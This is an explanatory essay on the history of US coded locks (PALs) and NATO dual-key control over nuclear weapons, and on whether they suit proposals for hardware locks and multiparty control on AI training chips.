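# Nuclear weapon locks and NATO dual-key control as models for locks on AI chips

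## Coded locks, dual-key control and AI chip locks explained

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock on a nuclear weapon. The United States began fitting PALs in the early 1960s, starting with weapons it kept in Europe for its NATO allies. In the same period, it held some of those weapons under dual-key control, so that none could be fired unless two governments each acted. Some researchers who study AI regulation now cite these arrangements as precedents. They want to put a comparable lock on the specialised processors that train AI systems, or to share the decision to start a very large training run among several parties.

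### Warheads, carriers and custody

The warhead is the part of a weapon that contains the nuclear explosive. The missile that carries it is a delivery vehicle. The Department of Defense's *Glossary* (2020) uses "delivery system" for the vehicle together with its platform, such as a Trident missile and the submarine that launches it. The same distinction applies to a bomb and the aircraft that drops it.

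Congress wrote this division into law. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* section still uses the language of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which defines an "atomic weapon" as a device that uses atomic energy and whose main purpose is to serve as a weapon, "exclusive of the means for transporting or propelling the device" where those means are separable. A fighter-bomber or a missile without its warhead is therefore not an atomic weapon, and the United States could supply either to an ally.

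An allied squadron could own the aircraft, fit the equipment and practise the mission, but it had no right to the warhead. As now worded, the U.S. Code's *Prohibitions governing atomic weapons* forbids anyone to transfer, receive or possess an atomic weapon except as a neighbouring section allows. That section, in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, lets the President direct the delivery of complete weapons to the Department of Defense, but not to allies. Since an amendment of July 1958, the President may let allies have non-nuclear parts, military reactors and certain nuclear materials, each under conditions. One stated purpose is to improve an ally's training and readiness.

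The United States had to keep custody of the warhead, meaning legal and physical possession. Under *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's public handbook on nuclear weapons, the custodian is responsible for who may move, transfer or access a weapon or its parts. Earlier, the "custody dispute" in Washington was about whether civilians or the military should hold the bombs. According to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, the civilian Atomic Energy Commission held all but a few dozen of about 1,000 bombs in 1953, but by 1961 the military held 90 percent of about 18,000.

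In December 1957, NATO's heads of government decided to set up stocks of nuclear weapons, under American control, for the alliance's forces. The United States then negotiated a separate agreement with each ally concerned. A State Department paper of February 1961 cites a typical clause, from the agreement with West Germany, which made custody "the responsibility of the United States" and provided for American personnel on site. The agreements did not define how American control would work or commit the United States to release the weapons at any particular time. The State Department did not receive copies of the military's technical arrangements until January 30, 1961.

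That vagueness did little harm while the warhead stayed in an American bunker. But American forces also mounted warheads on allied planes and missiles, as the 1965 press report *N.A.T.O. Allies Have Nuclear Warheads* recounted. Once a warhead was on a missile with a foreign crew or an aircraft with a foreign pilot, the statute's distinction between weapon and carrier no longer settled who controlled the combined weapon, and locks came to seem necessary.

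### What a PAL does

The Department of Defense defines a permissive action link as any device built into or attached to a nuclear weapon system that will "preclude arming and/or launching" until someone enters the right code or combination. Cables and equipment outside the weapon can count as part of the device. The definition is broad enough to cover both the early dial locks and the electronic ones that followed.

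A crew that has a nuclear weapon with a coded lock and an aircraft to deliver it cannot arm the weapon without the code, even if it intends to use it. The code holder may be on another continent, and the weapon stays locked unless they send the few digits needed to arm it.

American officials have been fairly modest about what these locks achieve. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a chapter of a safety manual, says that PALs "delay" deliberate unauthorised acts, not that they prevent them. A thief with good tools and enough time might get past the lock, so somebody still has to guard the weapon. A State Department lawyer named Pender made much the same point when officials were first considering such devices. OpEdNews' *The U S Nuclear Presence* (a repost of a briefing book by the National Security Archive) quotes his argument that a lock could "not preclude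 seizure of, or unauthorized access to, the weapon", although it would probably remove the main motive for seizing it. Pender concluded that a lock might not settle the custody problem. The United States wanted to control possession of the weapons as well as their use.

PALs are also separate from the parts of a weapon that prevent accidents. The Department of Defense requires that, before a weapon receives its enabling signals, the chance of a premature detonation not exceed one in a million in a crash or fire, or one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions. Engineers can work towards such figures because lightning and burning fuel, unlike people trying to bypass a PAL, do not adapt to the design. The handbook's design criteria set no comparable figure for how well a PAL must resist those people.

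The Department of Defense notes that insiders talk of an "always/never rule", under which a nuclear weapon must always work when it is supposed to and never detonate when it is not. The always/never dilemma is that measures that help meet one requirement can undermine the other. For example, a lock that stops a thief will also stop a crew that has a valid order but no code.

### Two governments, or two people

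Dual-key control, which is different from a PAL, requires two governments to each act before a weapon can be used, so each has a veto.

Suppose an allied aircraft carries an American bomb fitted with a PAL whose code only the Americans hold. If the allied government orders a strike and Washington disagrees, Washington can withhold the code and the bomb stays inert. But the PAL doesn't let the ally block a strike that Washington wants, because the Americans can open the lock whenever they like. Under dual-key control, either government can block a strike, because each must perform a step that the other can't.

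Dual-key control can work without a key. Under the procedure in the 1996 Department of Defense manual, orders travel down two chains of command. Senior NATO commanders authorize the allied unit to carry out the mission, while American commanders authorize the American custodial unit to transfer and release the weapon. The custodial unit hands the weapon over only when a valid order has arrived through both chains. The United States can refuse by leaving the warhead in storage, and the ally can refuse by keeping its aircraft on the ground.

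The two vetoes are not quite equal. An ally whose veto rests on owning the aircraft can stop that aircraft, but it has much less say over what the Americans do with a bomb in their custody, including whether they move it elsewhere. An American-held PAL code can also serve as the American half of a dual-key arrangement, which is one reason people confuse coded locks with dual-key control.

The two-person rule requires at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon, each able to recognise a wrong or unauthorised step by the other. Unlike in dual-key control, they belong to the same force and answer to the same government. The rule guards against one person who is mad, careless or bribed. It gives a foreign government no control over the weapon, and it places no check on the President, who remains, in the Department of Defense's words, "the sole authority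 for employing U.S. nuclear weapons".

### AI chips and compute

AI chips are processors that companies use in large numbers to train and run advanced AI models. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) use the term only for high-end data-centre chips, not for the processors in phones and game consoles. Compute is the processing power available for training and running models. During training, a model learns from data, and this stage takes more compute than any other part of development.

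Some round numbers show why one chip is never enough. Suppose that a training run needs 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and that a single chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ of them a second. Then

10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ seconds,

or nearly 800 years. Ten thousand such chips, if they divided the work perfectly, would finish in about 29 days. In practice they also have to exchange partial results throughout the run, so developers gather them in one data centre, or a few, and join them with very fast connections.

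AI chips appeal to regulators because they are easier to control than data and algorithms, which are easy to copy and hard to withhold. Sastry and colleagues argue that chips are physical objects from a handful of suppliers, so a seller can refuse to ship them. A cluster of thousands of chips also uses so much electricity that it is hard to hide.

Finding the cluster does not reveal what it is being used for. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) contrasts this with nuclear inspection. Inspectors at an enrichment plant can tell reactor fuel from bomb material by measuring how enriched the uranium is, but inspectors at an AI data centre would find no physical trace that distinguishes a permitted computation from a forbidden one. This is the reason for building the check into the chip.

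### What a hardware lock could do

A hardware lock is a mechanism in or attached to an AI chip that stops or limits the chip's work unless a condition is met. Policy papers usually group such locks under "hardware-enabled mechanisms", a wider term that also covers devices that only gather information. Similar mechanisms are already in common use. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a Washington think tank, cites the hardware that keeps unauthorised applications off an iPhone and Google's remote checks for compromised chips in its data centres.

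The least restrictive use of a hardware mechanism on an AI chip is reporting. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes location verification, which could let owners of exported chips show cheaply that they still have the chips and are complying with export controls. A chip that only reports keeps working whatever it reports, so the mechanism is more like a seal or an alarm than a lock.

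A chip could also limit what its owner does with it. One proposal that Sastry and colleagues discuss would let a chip communicate at full speed with an approved group of other chips and only very slowly with the rest. Small jobs would run as usual, but the owner could not connect thousands of chips into a cluster fit for training a frontier model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that such limits could be commercially attractive, because governments might allow exports of limited chips to countries where they would block unrestricted ones.

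The mechanism could also stop the chip from working. CNAS (January 2024) described one version, an operating licence. A security module would make the chip's operation depend on a digital key that the manufacturer or a regulator renewed at intervals. If the licence lapsed, the chip would shut down or, in a milder version, slow down. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) combines periodic authorisation with chips that lock themselves when someone tampers with them. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across each chip so that an attacker could not bypass the lock by defeating just one.

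Only the stopping function is much like a PAL, and even there the normal state is reversed. A warhead stays locked unless an order comes to use it, whereas a licensed chip normally runs and is locked only if permission doesn't arrive.

### Where the comparison comes from

Nuclear comparisons are common in this literature, but few concern locks. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) likens the possible effects of AI on international security to those of nuclear technology, and *Superintelligence Strategy* describes how governments could treat advanced chips like fissile material, which is used to make nuclear bombs. The explicit comparison with PALs comes from Sastry and colleagues, nineteen authors from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, who cite them as a precedent for multiparty control, under which a computation starts only when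 several parties have approved it cryptographically. They call the proposal speculative and suggest that only extreme scenarios may justify it.

They describe permissive action links (PALs) as systems that "require multiple authorized individuals" to unlock a weapon, but that is closer to the two-person rule. By the official definition, a PAL requires a code. Procedure may divide that code between two people or leave it with one authority, and in the NATO case what mattered was that the authority was American. If several governments or institutions are each meant to hold a veto over a training run, dual-key control is the better nuclear parallel. A PAL is more like an operating licence that one regulator or manufacturer can decline to renew.

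How useful the nuclear cases are to anyone planning a lock for AI chips depends on whether their engineering and politics carry over. A PAL sits inside a weapon that American soldiers guard, so it never had to work alone. A chip lock would sit in the buyer's own building, with no American unit guarding it. Pender worried that a weapon might be seized, but a chip that has been sold is already in the buyer's hands. On the political side, Britain, Italy, Turkey and West Germany accepted weapons that Washington could refuse to release, while France refused to have them on its soil. A government that buys chips with an American lock inside faces a similar choice about machines it means to use every day.

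## The alert aircraft in Germany and Turkey that led to coded locks

American law required the United States to keep custody of every warhead it stationed with an ally. By 1960, custody at some airfields in West Germany and Turkey consisted of one American sentry standing near an allied aircraft loaded with a nuclear bomb. The permissive action link, a coded lock, was first developed to fix this arrangement.

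A squadron kept a few aircraft on quick reaction alert, loaded and with a pilot in the cockpit, so that they could leave at the first warning of a Soviet attack. An aircraft whose bomb was still in a bunker might never get off the ground. In its *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), the Pentagon's Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy) conceded that quick reaction and swift release were not "by any means compatible" with protection against accidental detonation or launch.

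The rules were stricter in the United States. National Guard units ran more than half of the country's active air defence sites, but Guardsmen could not have custody of the warheads on their own missiles because they were not Defense Department employees. As late as January 1969, a separate custodial detachment at each site controlled access to the plug that armed the warhead.

### The committee's tour

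The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, a panel of senators and representatives that oversaw the American nuclear programme, was suspicious before it saw any of these airfields. In 1958 it had backed amendments to the Atomic Energy Act that let allies receive more nuclear help. James Ramey recalled in *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy* (1960) that Defense Department witnesses had promised at the time to keep the nuclear components in American custody, separate from the aircraft or missile. Within two years American warheads were on foreign-owned missiles, and the committee learned of it officially only because it asked. Ramey wrote that "fictions" about custody had developed between the Atomic Energy Commission and the Pentagon, and wondered whether they now extended to the allies.

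In November and December 1960, Chet Holifield, a congressman from California, and four fellow subcommittee members visited 15 nuclear installations in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos laboratory who advised the committee, went with them.

The surviving account of what they saw is unclear on some details. An alert aircraft stood on the runway with a foreign pilot in the cockpit and nuclear weapons ready to use. The only visible American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. At the German airfield, one of the visitors asked the sentry what he would do if the pilot suddenly took off. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

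Agnew's correction makes sense because another pilot could replace a dead one, while a bomb shot through its electrical system would probably not work. But the exchange also shows how little the sentry could do. The pilot might be acting on a whim, or on orders from German commanders who had decided to go ahead without the Americans. If he had orders, the whole base would be on his side.

Holifield described the tour to General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at a closed hearing recorded in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Executive Session* (1962). He said the United States had technical custody of the weapons but "for all practical purposes" had turned them over to friendly nations, keeping "just a token custody". Allied forces could in effect have taken the weapons if they wanted them. American diplomats, however, had assured the Soviet government in an exchange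 of notes that the United States kept "exclusive custody" of the weapons stockpiled for NATO forces, as the State Department recorded in February 1961.

The subcommittee sent its report to the President in February 1961. The members worried about sabotage, coups in unstable countries and accidents. At one base they had found that contact with NATO's commander in Paris, General Lauris Norstad, depended on commercial and local telephone lines. They wanted at least two American guards with every weapon in transit, whatever the host government provided, and they opposed building the planned missile sites in Turkey. They also wanted a new way to arm and disarm weapons, so that whoever held one could not misuse it.

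Some of these members had expected to find loose control, and the report also questioned whether the whole alliance needed re-evaluation. But the administration later came close to agreeing with them about custody. At a briefing in May 1962, its officials told the committee that they did not want detailed publicity about alert aircraft until locks had made American custody more effective.

### A lock in place of more guards

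During the tour, Agnew had suggested putting an electronic device in each weapon, with a master control held by the Americans, to protect against seizure or what Holifield called a "Colonel's Revolt". On January 5, 1961, two weeks before John F. Kennedy became President, the laboratories sent a memo by Agnew to Major General A. D. Starbird at the Atomic Energy Commission. It proposed a small coded receiver deep inside the weapon that would keep the arming circuits open until it received the right signal.

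Until then, the argument about custody had been about who guarded the bombs, who employed the guards and how many guards there were. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, had argued in 1948 that civilians should keep the bombs because the armed forces lacked the skill to look after them. The memo gave Washington another option, which was to leave the bombs under the allied aircraft, where Norstad wanted them, but make them useless to the pilots until an American supplied the code.

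Inside the Pentagon, Marvin Stern, an assistant director of defense research and engineering, took up the idea. On March 22, 1961, Stern sent Deputy Secretary of Defense Roswell Gilpatric a paper proposing what Stern called interlocks, which could be mechanical or electronic. Pender (1961), in *Atomic Stockpiles*, a memorandum to the State Department's legal adviser, set the two kinds against three dangers:

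- A local commander, knowing how bad the communications were, might fire without waiting for orders.
- The order might come so late that an attack destroyed the weapons first.
- Allied personnel might seize a weapon and fire it.

Pender judged that an electronic interlock could deal with both early firing and allied seizure. It might also help with late orders, because the arming signal could tell the launch officer that it was time to fire. If developed far enough, such a system could let the President personally control the final arming of the weapons, but Stern thought it was still some years away. A mechanical interlock was already available, or nearly so. It would reduce or remove the danger of allied seizure but do little to stop an American commander from firing too soon.

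The Joint Chiefs of Staff answered nearly two months after Stern, and they wanted no change. They held that commanders had to balance safety against readiness, along with factors such as trust among the allies and faith in military discipline, and that no single device could improve both safety and readiness. Their worry was reasonable, because a lock adds another thing that must work in the first minutes of a war, and the committee itself had found the telephone lines inadequate. Pender thought they had assumed what they needed to prove. A code sent from headquarters could make a weapon safer and also give its crew a clearer order to fire.

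Pender found the tone of the Chiefs' paper more disturbing than its conclusion. The Chiefs seemed to expect that units under attack would use their weapons almost automatically, without waiting for the President. They noted that American custodians could destroy weapons about to fall into enemy hands, but did not say the same about weapons that an ally was about to take. Pender added that American custodial arrangements were not always designed to guard against seizure by friendly forces.

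Even so, Pender doubted that a lock would end the quarrel with Congress, because allied forces could still get at a locked bomb. The administration also could not legalise the alert arrangements on its own. In a *Memorandum to President Kennedy* of July 1962, General Maxwell Taylor advised that the executive branch accepted Congress's view of the law, under which the President could transfer nuclear weapons to allies in peacetime only by treaty or with the approval of both houses.

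Earlier, in the summer of 1960, the State Department had sent an official to inspect the custody arrangements at typical sites. He got no farther than Paris because Norstad objected to a purely American inspection of NATO bases.

The Berlin crisis led Kennedy to take up the matter again. On August 31, 1961, two weeks after East Germany began to close the border in Berlin, he asked a task force under General Earle Partridge to give urgent attention to the control of nuclear weapons in NATO Europe. According to the briefing book reposted by OpEdNews, Partridge found the safeguards on weapons under American control adequate but recommended steps to prevent the seizure of weapons assigned to allied forces. He also reported that "permissive links", as officials then called the locks, would strengthen control, and that the government should give priority to developing them.

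### Warheads first, locks later

The Kennedy administration had made no substantial new deployments of warheads for allied forces since taking office in January 1961. In the spring of 1962 Kennedy decided to resume them. The record of the *White House Briefing for Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (1962), held on May 1, shows that he did so before the locks were in place. Gilpatric told the committee members that about 500 warheads had gone to Europe for allied use before the pause. The Pentagon now proposed to send about 1,000 more: 125 for strike aircraft, 420 for the battlefield and 480 for air defence. This would bring the total to roughly 1,580 by July 1.

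Kennedy attached conditions to the new plan. Turkish strike aircraft would get no nuclear weapons under it for the time being, and no aircraft on quick reaction alert, American or allied, would carry a two-stage weapon (a hydrogen bomb). Installing locks was to have top priority, starting with the Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, thought that work on the Jupiters could start that summer and finish by the end of the year or the following autumn. When Holifield asked about the order of events, Gilpatric confirmed that the warheads would be sent out before the locks were installed.

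Senator Henry Jackson said this was proliferation rather than dispersal, and asked why allied strike aircraft could not carry conventional bombs. Gilpatric and McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, answered that the United States had already sold its allies aircraft and missiles meant for nuclear warheads. Gilpatric admitted this was the wrong order, but said the United States could not now withhold the warheads without being accused of bad faith. Since the administration would not keep the weapons away from allied units, it needed a way to control them once they were there.

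The locks were at an early stage. Taylor, then Kennedy's military adviser, had just visited the laboratories and described two projects in *Work Being Done on the Permissive Link* (1962). Sandia, a weapons engineering laboratory, had a simple combination lock that would be ready for the Jupiters that autumn. It would impose a two-to-four-hour delay on an intruder who knew how to take a warhead apart. The Livermore laboratory was working on a more ambitious lock that would also resist tampering, but the design would take several years and could not go into existing weapons.

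Taylor also noticed that nobody had told the scientists what the locks were for, and that they had set their own objectives. They needed to know how well a lock had to perform, which weapons it would go into and who in the chain of command would hold the code.

### Wiesner's options and Kennedy's order

On May 29 Jerome Wiesner, the President's science adviser, gave Kennedy a choice of five programmes, each including the weapons in the one before it. The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) contains both Wiesner's memorandum and Kennedy's order.

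| Option | Weapons to receive locks | Completion | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Jupiter warheads in Italy and Turkey, and bombs for allied aircraft normally on alert (four per squadron) | June 1963 | $2.9 million |
| II | All weapons assigned to allied forces, except those for British systems based in Britain | October 1963 | $8.1 million |
| III | All weapons assigned to allied forces, British systems included | December 1963 | $10.2 million |
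| IV | The same, plus American forces' NATO weapons in Europe, except those on American systems based in Britain | March 1964 | $15.2 million |
| V | The same, plus American systems in Britain and attack aircraft on carriers in European waters | August 1964 | about $23 million |

Wiesner thought the equipment left "something to be desired" but was good enough for a crash programme. Bombs and longer-range missiles would mostly get an electromechanical lock that needed a numerical code. As a stopgap, some bombs and the short-range weapons would get combination locks or have their arming plugs kept in self-destructing safes. The programme included no equipment for the Davy Crockett, which posed a special problem because it was so small and likely to be so close to the front.

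Wiesner explained that any level of command could hold the code, and that in an emergency a higher headquarters could release it to the American custodian beside the weapon. He presented this emergency release as reassurance for anyone who feared that locks would slow the forces down. Once the code was released, the weapon would be as ready as it had been without a lock, and no better controlled. The $23 million therefore bought Kennedy the option of central control, but he or his commanders still had to decide how much of it to use.

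Kennedy chose the largest programme. National Security Action Memorandum 160, dated June 6, 1962, committed the government to obtain locks for every nuclear weapon that NATO commands already had or were due to receive, whether American or allied forces would use it. The Secretary of Defense was to propose an installation schedule, and the Atomic Energy Commission was to begin urgent research on better devices.

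The Joint Chiefs, who had seen no need for change a year earlier, submitted a schedule on August 11. In September, Lemnitzer sent the White House an account of the work, *Joint Chiefs of Staff Briefing NATO Nuclear Capabilities and Problem Areas* (1962). The American command in Europe by then had orders to send surprise practice release messages to the weapon sites to test whether a code would get through. The following March, the National Security Council gave the programme the highest national priority in *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963).

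### The threat the lock was meant to meet

Popular accounts often connect these locks with a mad American general. Officials did worry about something of the kind. Wiesner listed four possible objectives for a lock:

- stopping a single psychotic;
- meeting the legal and political requirements of American control;
- preventing unauthorised use by "our own or allied military forces" in a crisis or in combat;
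- making a seized weapon useless to an organised group or a foreign power.

He thought existing measures at least partly met the first, and that the fourth would need a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tried to bypass the lock. Wiesner had taken the best equipment available and asked how quickly the government could install it. He did not choose among the four.

The order of events suggests that concern about allied forces led to the locks. Agnew raised the idea after seeing a foreign pilot in a loaded aircraft. The mechanical lock that Stern could offer at once was of little use against American commanders, and Partridge wanted new protection for the weapons assigned to allied forces. Wiesner's cheapest and fastest option covered only weapons on allied aircraft and missiles, and American units were not included until option IV. The Joint Committee, which had started the effort,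 never intended to lock weapons that were wholly in American hands. Holifield complained to Lemnitzer in 1962 that the executive branch had gone "a little bit further than we had anticipated", and Lemnitzer agreed that such weapons needed a very careful look first.

Yet Kennedy's order also covered weapons that American units would fire. Locks for every weapon assigned to allied forces would have cost $10.2 million, so more than half of the money in option V was for the American units' weapons. The memorandum contains no explanation for this. Part of the reason may have been a fear that American commanders would act hastily, which had also troubled Pender.

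Another likely reason is diplomatic. Holifield said that officials from the White House, the Pentagon and the State Department kept pressing for uniform treatment within NATO, and that they had taken two-stage weapons off American alert aircraft because the allies were not getting them. Locking only the allied weapons would have shown the Germans and Turks that Washington distrusted them. Kennedy evidently saw this difficulty, because in Memorandum 160 he told the Secretary of Defense to consult the State Department about the political problems of assigning some weapons to American forces and others to allies.

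## How the coded locks work, from dial locks to Category F

The first locks Kennedy ordered for NATO's weapons in 1962 were little more than combination dials and coded switches. Over the next two decades or so, the weapons laboratories added longer codes, several codes per weapon, and ways to disable a weapon if someone tried to break into it.

The outward features of these locks, including the code lengths and what happens after too many wrong entries, are fairly well documented, but their inner workings are not. The Department of Energy (2010) lets only people with a verified need to know see information that could help an adversary set off a weapon or stop the United States from using one. Outsiders have guessed that a PAL code might decrypt the timing data for the detonators or reconnect scrambled wires. Elliott (2005), in *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control*, treats both ideas as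 speculation, though the microcontrollers in recent weapons suggest that some cryptography goes on inside.

### From dial locks to twelve digits

The coded switch began as a safeguard against accidents. By 1960, engineers at the Sandia laboratory were fitting warheads with sensors that kept the arming circuits open until they detected conditions only a real launch would produce, such as the acceleration of a missile. These sensors couldn't work for atomic demolition munitions, which soldiers carried to the target and set off with a timer, because there was no launch to detect. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, recounts that a Sandia engineer, Don Wilkes, had invented a switch that could be used instead. It closed only after receiving a particular series of electrical pulses from outside the weapon. The pulses substituted for the launch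 conditions and were "a code but not in a cryptographic sense".

Sandia staff briefed Harold Agnew on such components in 1960. After touring the European airfields with the Joint Committee that winter, Agnew saw that the switch could also stop an unauthorised person from using a weapon. The switch was first called a "prescribed action link", but the armed services insisted on changing "prescribed" to "permissive". Stevens calls the change subtle but critical, because civilian and military officials were then arguing over who should control the weapons.

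Some weapons had only a mechanical combination lock, which allowed any number of attempts. Public descriptions differ on whether it had three, four or five digits, probably because there were several models. Depending on the weapon, the lock blocked an electrical circuit, kept a part from going into place or closed off the arming controls.

Category A, the first electromechanical PAL, was for missiles. A crew plugged a portable device into the weapon on the ground and entered four digits. The set Sandia's engineers carried to briefings in Washington weighed about 25 pounds with its batteries. Once the locks reached Europe, the batteries and their chargers became unreliable, and Sandia had to keep engineers there to help the troops.

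Category B was for bombs. It needed fewer wires, so a pilot could take off with the bomb still locked and unlock it from the cockpit. The pilot of an alert aircraft in Germany therefore did not need the code until the aircraft was in the air. Crews could also check the code, change it or relock the bomb. Later versions shut down after a few wrong entries.

The main features of each type, as Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Principles of Nuclear Weapons Security and Safety* (1997) and Elliott describe them, are these:

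| Lock | Code length | Codes accepted | After wrong entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dial lock | 3 to 5 digits | One | No limit |
| Category A | 4 digits | One | No limit |
| Category B | 4 digits | One | Lockout in later versions |
| Category C | 6 digits | One | Lockout |
| Category D | 6 digits | Several | Lockout |
| Category F | 12 digits | Several | Lockout |

The public lists have no Category E, and many leave out Category C, which may have been a late model of B. Elliott dates the big improvement, which came with Categories D and F, to the 1980s. That is probably too late for Category D, since engineers first designed it for the warhead of the Lance missile, which the Army fielded in the 1970s.

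Category D accepted up to six different codes, any of which could unlock the weapon. Different weapons needed different codes partly because a technician who opened one to replace its power supply might learn its code, according to *Nuclear Command and Control* (Anderson, 2020), a chapter of a security engineering textbook. Using the same code for every weapon in Europe would therefore have been reckless. One solution was a group code, which opened only a small batch of warheads.

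But planners also wanted the President to be able to unlock everything with one message. Later, as American strategy moved away from all-out retaliation, a President might want to release only some weapons, such as the nuclear artillery in Germany. A lock with several codes can serve all these purposes. One code might unlock a single battery's shells, another all the artillery in the country, and a third every weapon in Europe. Headquarters would then send whichever code matched the order.

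Categories D and F also accept training codes, which make the weapon respond as if the crew had armed it but leave it unarmed. Crews can therefore rehearse the whole procedure without receiving a real code.

The new locks spread slowly. In 1981, nineteen years after Kennedy's order, about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical locks. Anderson gives the same proportion but describes the locks as four-digit code locks. According to Elliott, by 2005 Category F locks protected three versions of the B61 bomb for fighter-bombers, the kind of aircraft that had prompted the effort to lock weapons. The bombs and cruise missiles carried by heavy bombers had Category D locks.

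### How hard a code is to guess

A four-digit code has 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 possible values. Suppose that someone chose the code at random and that the lock shuts down after five wrong tries. (The real limits are not public.) An intruder who makes five different guesses has a chance of

5 ÷ 10,000 = 1 in 2,000.

The same calculation gives much smaller chances for longer codes. Without a limit on tries, security depends on the time needed to try every value, shown here at ten seconds per try.

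| Code length | Possible values | Chance of success in five tries | Time to try every value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 digits | 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 28 hours |
| 6 digits | 1 million | 1 in 200,000 | 116 days |
| 12 digits | 1 trillion | 1 in 200 billion | about 317,000 years |

The early locks had short codes and allowed unlimited tries, so they depended on someone noticing the intruder. Elliott points out that with Category A, a rogue officer on a busy base would not have time to try every combination, but a thief who had taken the weapon away would. Later locks limited the number of tries, which made even a short code useful against a thief. But the limit also meant that a saboteur, or a nervous soldier making mistakes, could disable a weapon by entering wrong codes.

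Accepting several codes makes guessing easier. If any of six codes will open a Category D lock, then six of the million possible values are correct, and five guesses have about a 1 in 33,000 chance of success. That is six times the chance with a single six-digit code, though still far lower than with a four-digit one. With twelve digits, the added risk hardly matters. According to Anderson, the weapons laboratories found that people could not reliably use codes longer than that in battle.

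The odds also change if the intruder is someone trusted with part of the code. Suppose two officers each hold two digits of a four-digit code, so that neither can open the weapon alone. Each officer is missing only two digits, which leaves 100 possibilities, so five tries would succeed 1 time in 20. With a six-digit code split in half, the chance is 1 in 200. With twelve digits it is 1 in 200,000, the same as an outsider's chance against a six-digit code. A code split evenly between two people must therefore be twice as long to protect against either of them as well as the shorter code protects against an outsider.

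A better way to divide a code is to give each officer a four-digit number, chosen so that the two numbers add up to the code, ignoring any fifth digit. If the code is 4719, one officer might hold 8302 and the other 6417, because 8302 + 6417 = 14719. An officer who knows only one number learns nothing about the code, because each of the 10,000 possible codes has a partner number that would produce it. Anderson notes that banks use this principle to manage the keys for cash machines.

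### Getting round the lock

The designers always worried more about an intruder bypassing the lock than guessing its code. A twelve-digit code offers no protection if an intruder can ignore the keypad and connect the circuit behind it. Sandia's 1962 combination lock would have delayed a skilled intruder for only a few hours, and a longer combination would not have lengthened the delay.

The simplest locks were attached to a weapon's electrical circuits, and their designers soon recognised that an expert could wire around them. They then buried the lock deep inside the weapon, as Agnew's memo of January 1961 had proposed. To bypass it, an intruder would have to take the weapon apart and reassemble it correctly, which takes much longer and needs rarer skills.

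Even so, a foreign government that had captured a weapon might have the time and skills to get past the lock. In 1961, scientists at the Livermore laboratory gave up on making an indestructible lock and worked instead on a tamper response, which would make the weapon ruin itself if anyone interfered with the lock. The work moved to Sandia in mid-1963, and by 1964 tests had shown that the idea could work. The team finished by mid-1965, but no weapon programme was ready to use the result. Stevens writes that Sandia set the technology aside "to await a customer" and disbanded the team. Weapons with Category D and F locks later used it.

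Official descriptions of the finished systems are brief. The Department of Defense distinguishes active protection, which may detect tampering and disable critical parts of the warhead, from command disablement, which does similar damage when someone deliberately activates it. An American custodian whose position was about to fall could use command disablement before the enemy started work on the weapon. In the early 1960s, the emergency plan was to set off explosive charges fastened to the outside of the weapons. Stevens watched troops in Europe practise this and admired their speed, but was alarmed by the damage that real charges would do to everything nearby.

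Tamper response also makes legitimate maintenance harder. A weapon has to go back to the factory after a false alarm, so technicians need a separate code to switch off the protection before servicing it, and that code needs guarding too. Some weapons were too small to hide a lock inside. According to Anderson, demolition munitions were instead stored in containers that could sense tampering.

According to Anderson, the designers also had to assume that a hostile government might steal a shipment of bombs and be willing to lose several of them, and some of its technicians, to get one that works. A tamper response that usually works is not good enough against such a thief. When engineers tested a control device that destroyed itself to protect its codes, chip fragments a millimetre across survived. They then rewrote the software to store the secret in two parts, more than a millimetre apart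 on the chip.

Nobody had defined the threat, so Sandia had no specification to test its locks against and relied on people trying to break them. The National Security Agency, the government's codebreaking service, spent about two weeks trying to pick a prototype of Wilkes's switch and failed. John Kane, an engineer in Wilkes's own division at Sandia, was not convinced and found a way to pick it. Sandia later set up a "blackhat" group to attack its designers' work, and from 1963 to 1965 it also hired two outside contractors. Stevens points out that independence is supposed to be essential for such tests, but the successful attacker worked alongside the designer and knew the technology intimately.

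These tests covered only the hardware, not how people stored and handed over the codes, so they could not show whether an intruder might steal a code.

Anderson quotes the strongest public claim for the later locks, made in the 1980s, that someone with the weapon, its drawings and the skills of a national laboratory still could not detonate it without the code. People with access to the classified tests may have had good grounds to believe this, but outsiders cannot check it. The Pentagon's 1996 manual says only that PALs delay unauthorised use. At the start of the 1980s, half the weapons in Europe lacked such a lock.

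### Locks against people, links against accidents

A fire or a lightning strike can send current through a weapon without anyone entering a code, so American weapons have a separate set of devices to prevent accidental detonation.

The Department of Defense describes a design in which a barrier surrounds the parts that fire the detonators and keeps stray electricity out. The barrier has a gate, called a strong link, so that the weapon can still work. The strong link is a tough switch that stays disconnected until it receives one particular signal. Inside the barrier is a weak link, a part that the weapon needs to detonate but that fails early in an accident, such as a capacitor that fire destroys at a fairly low temperature. In a fire, the weak link fails before the strong link or the barrier gives way, so the weapon can no longer detonate. Engineers try to put the two links side by side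 so that they go through the same fire.

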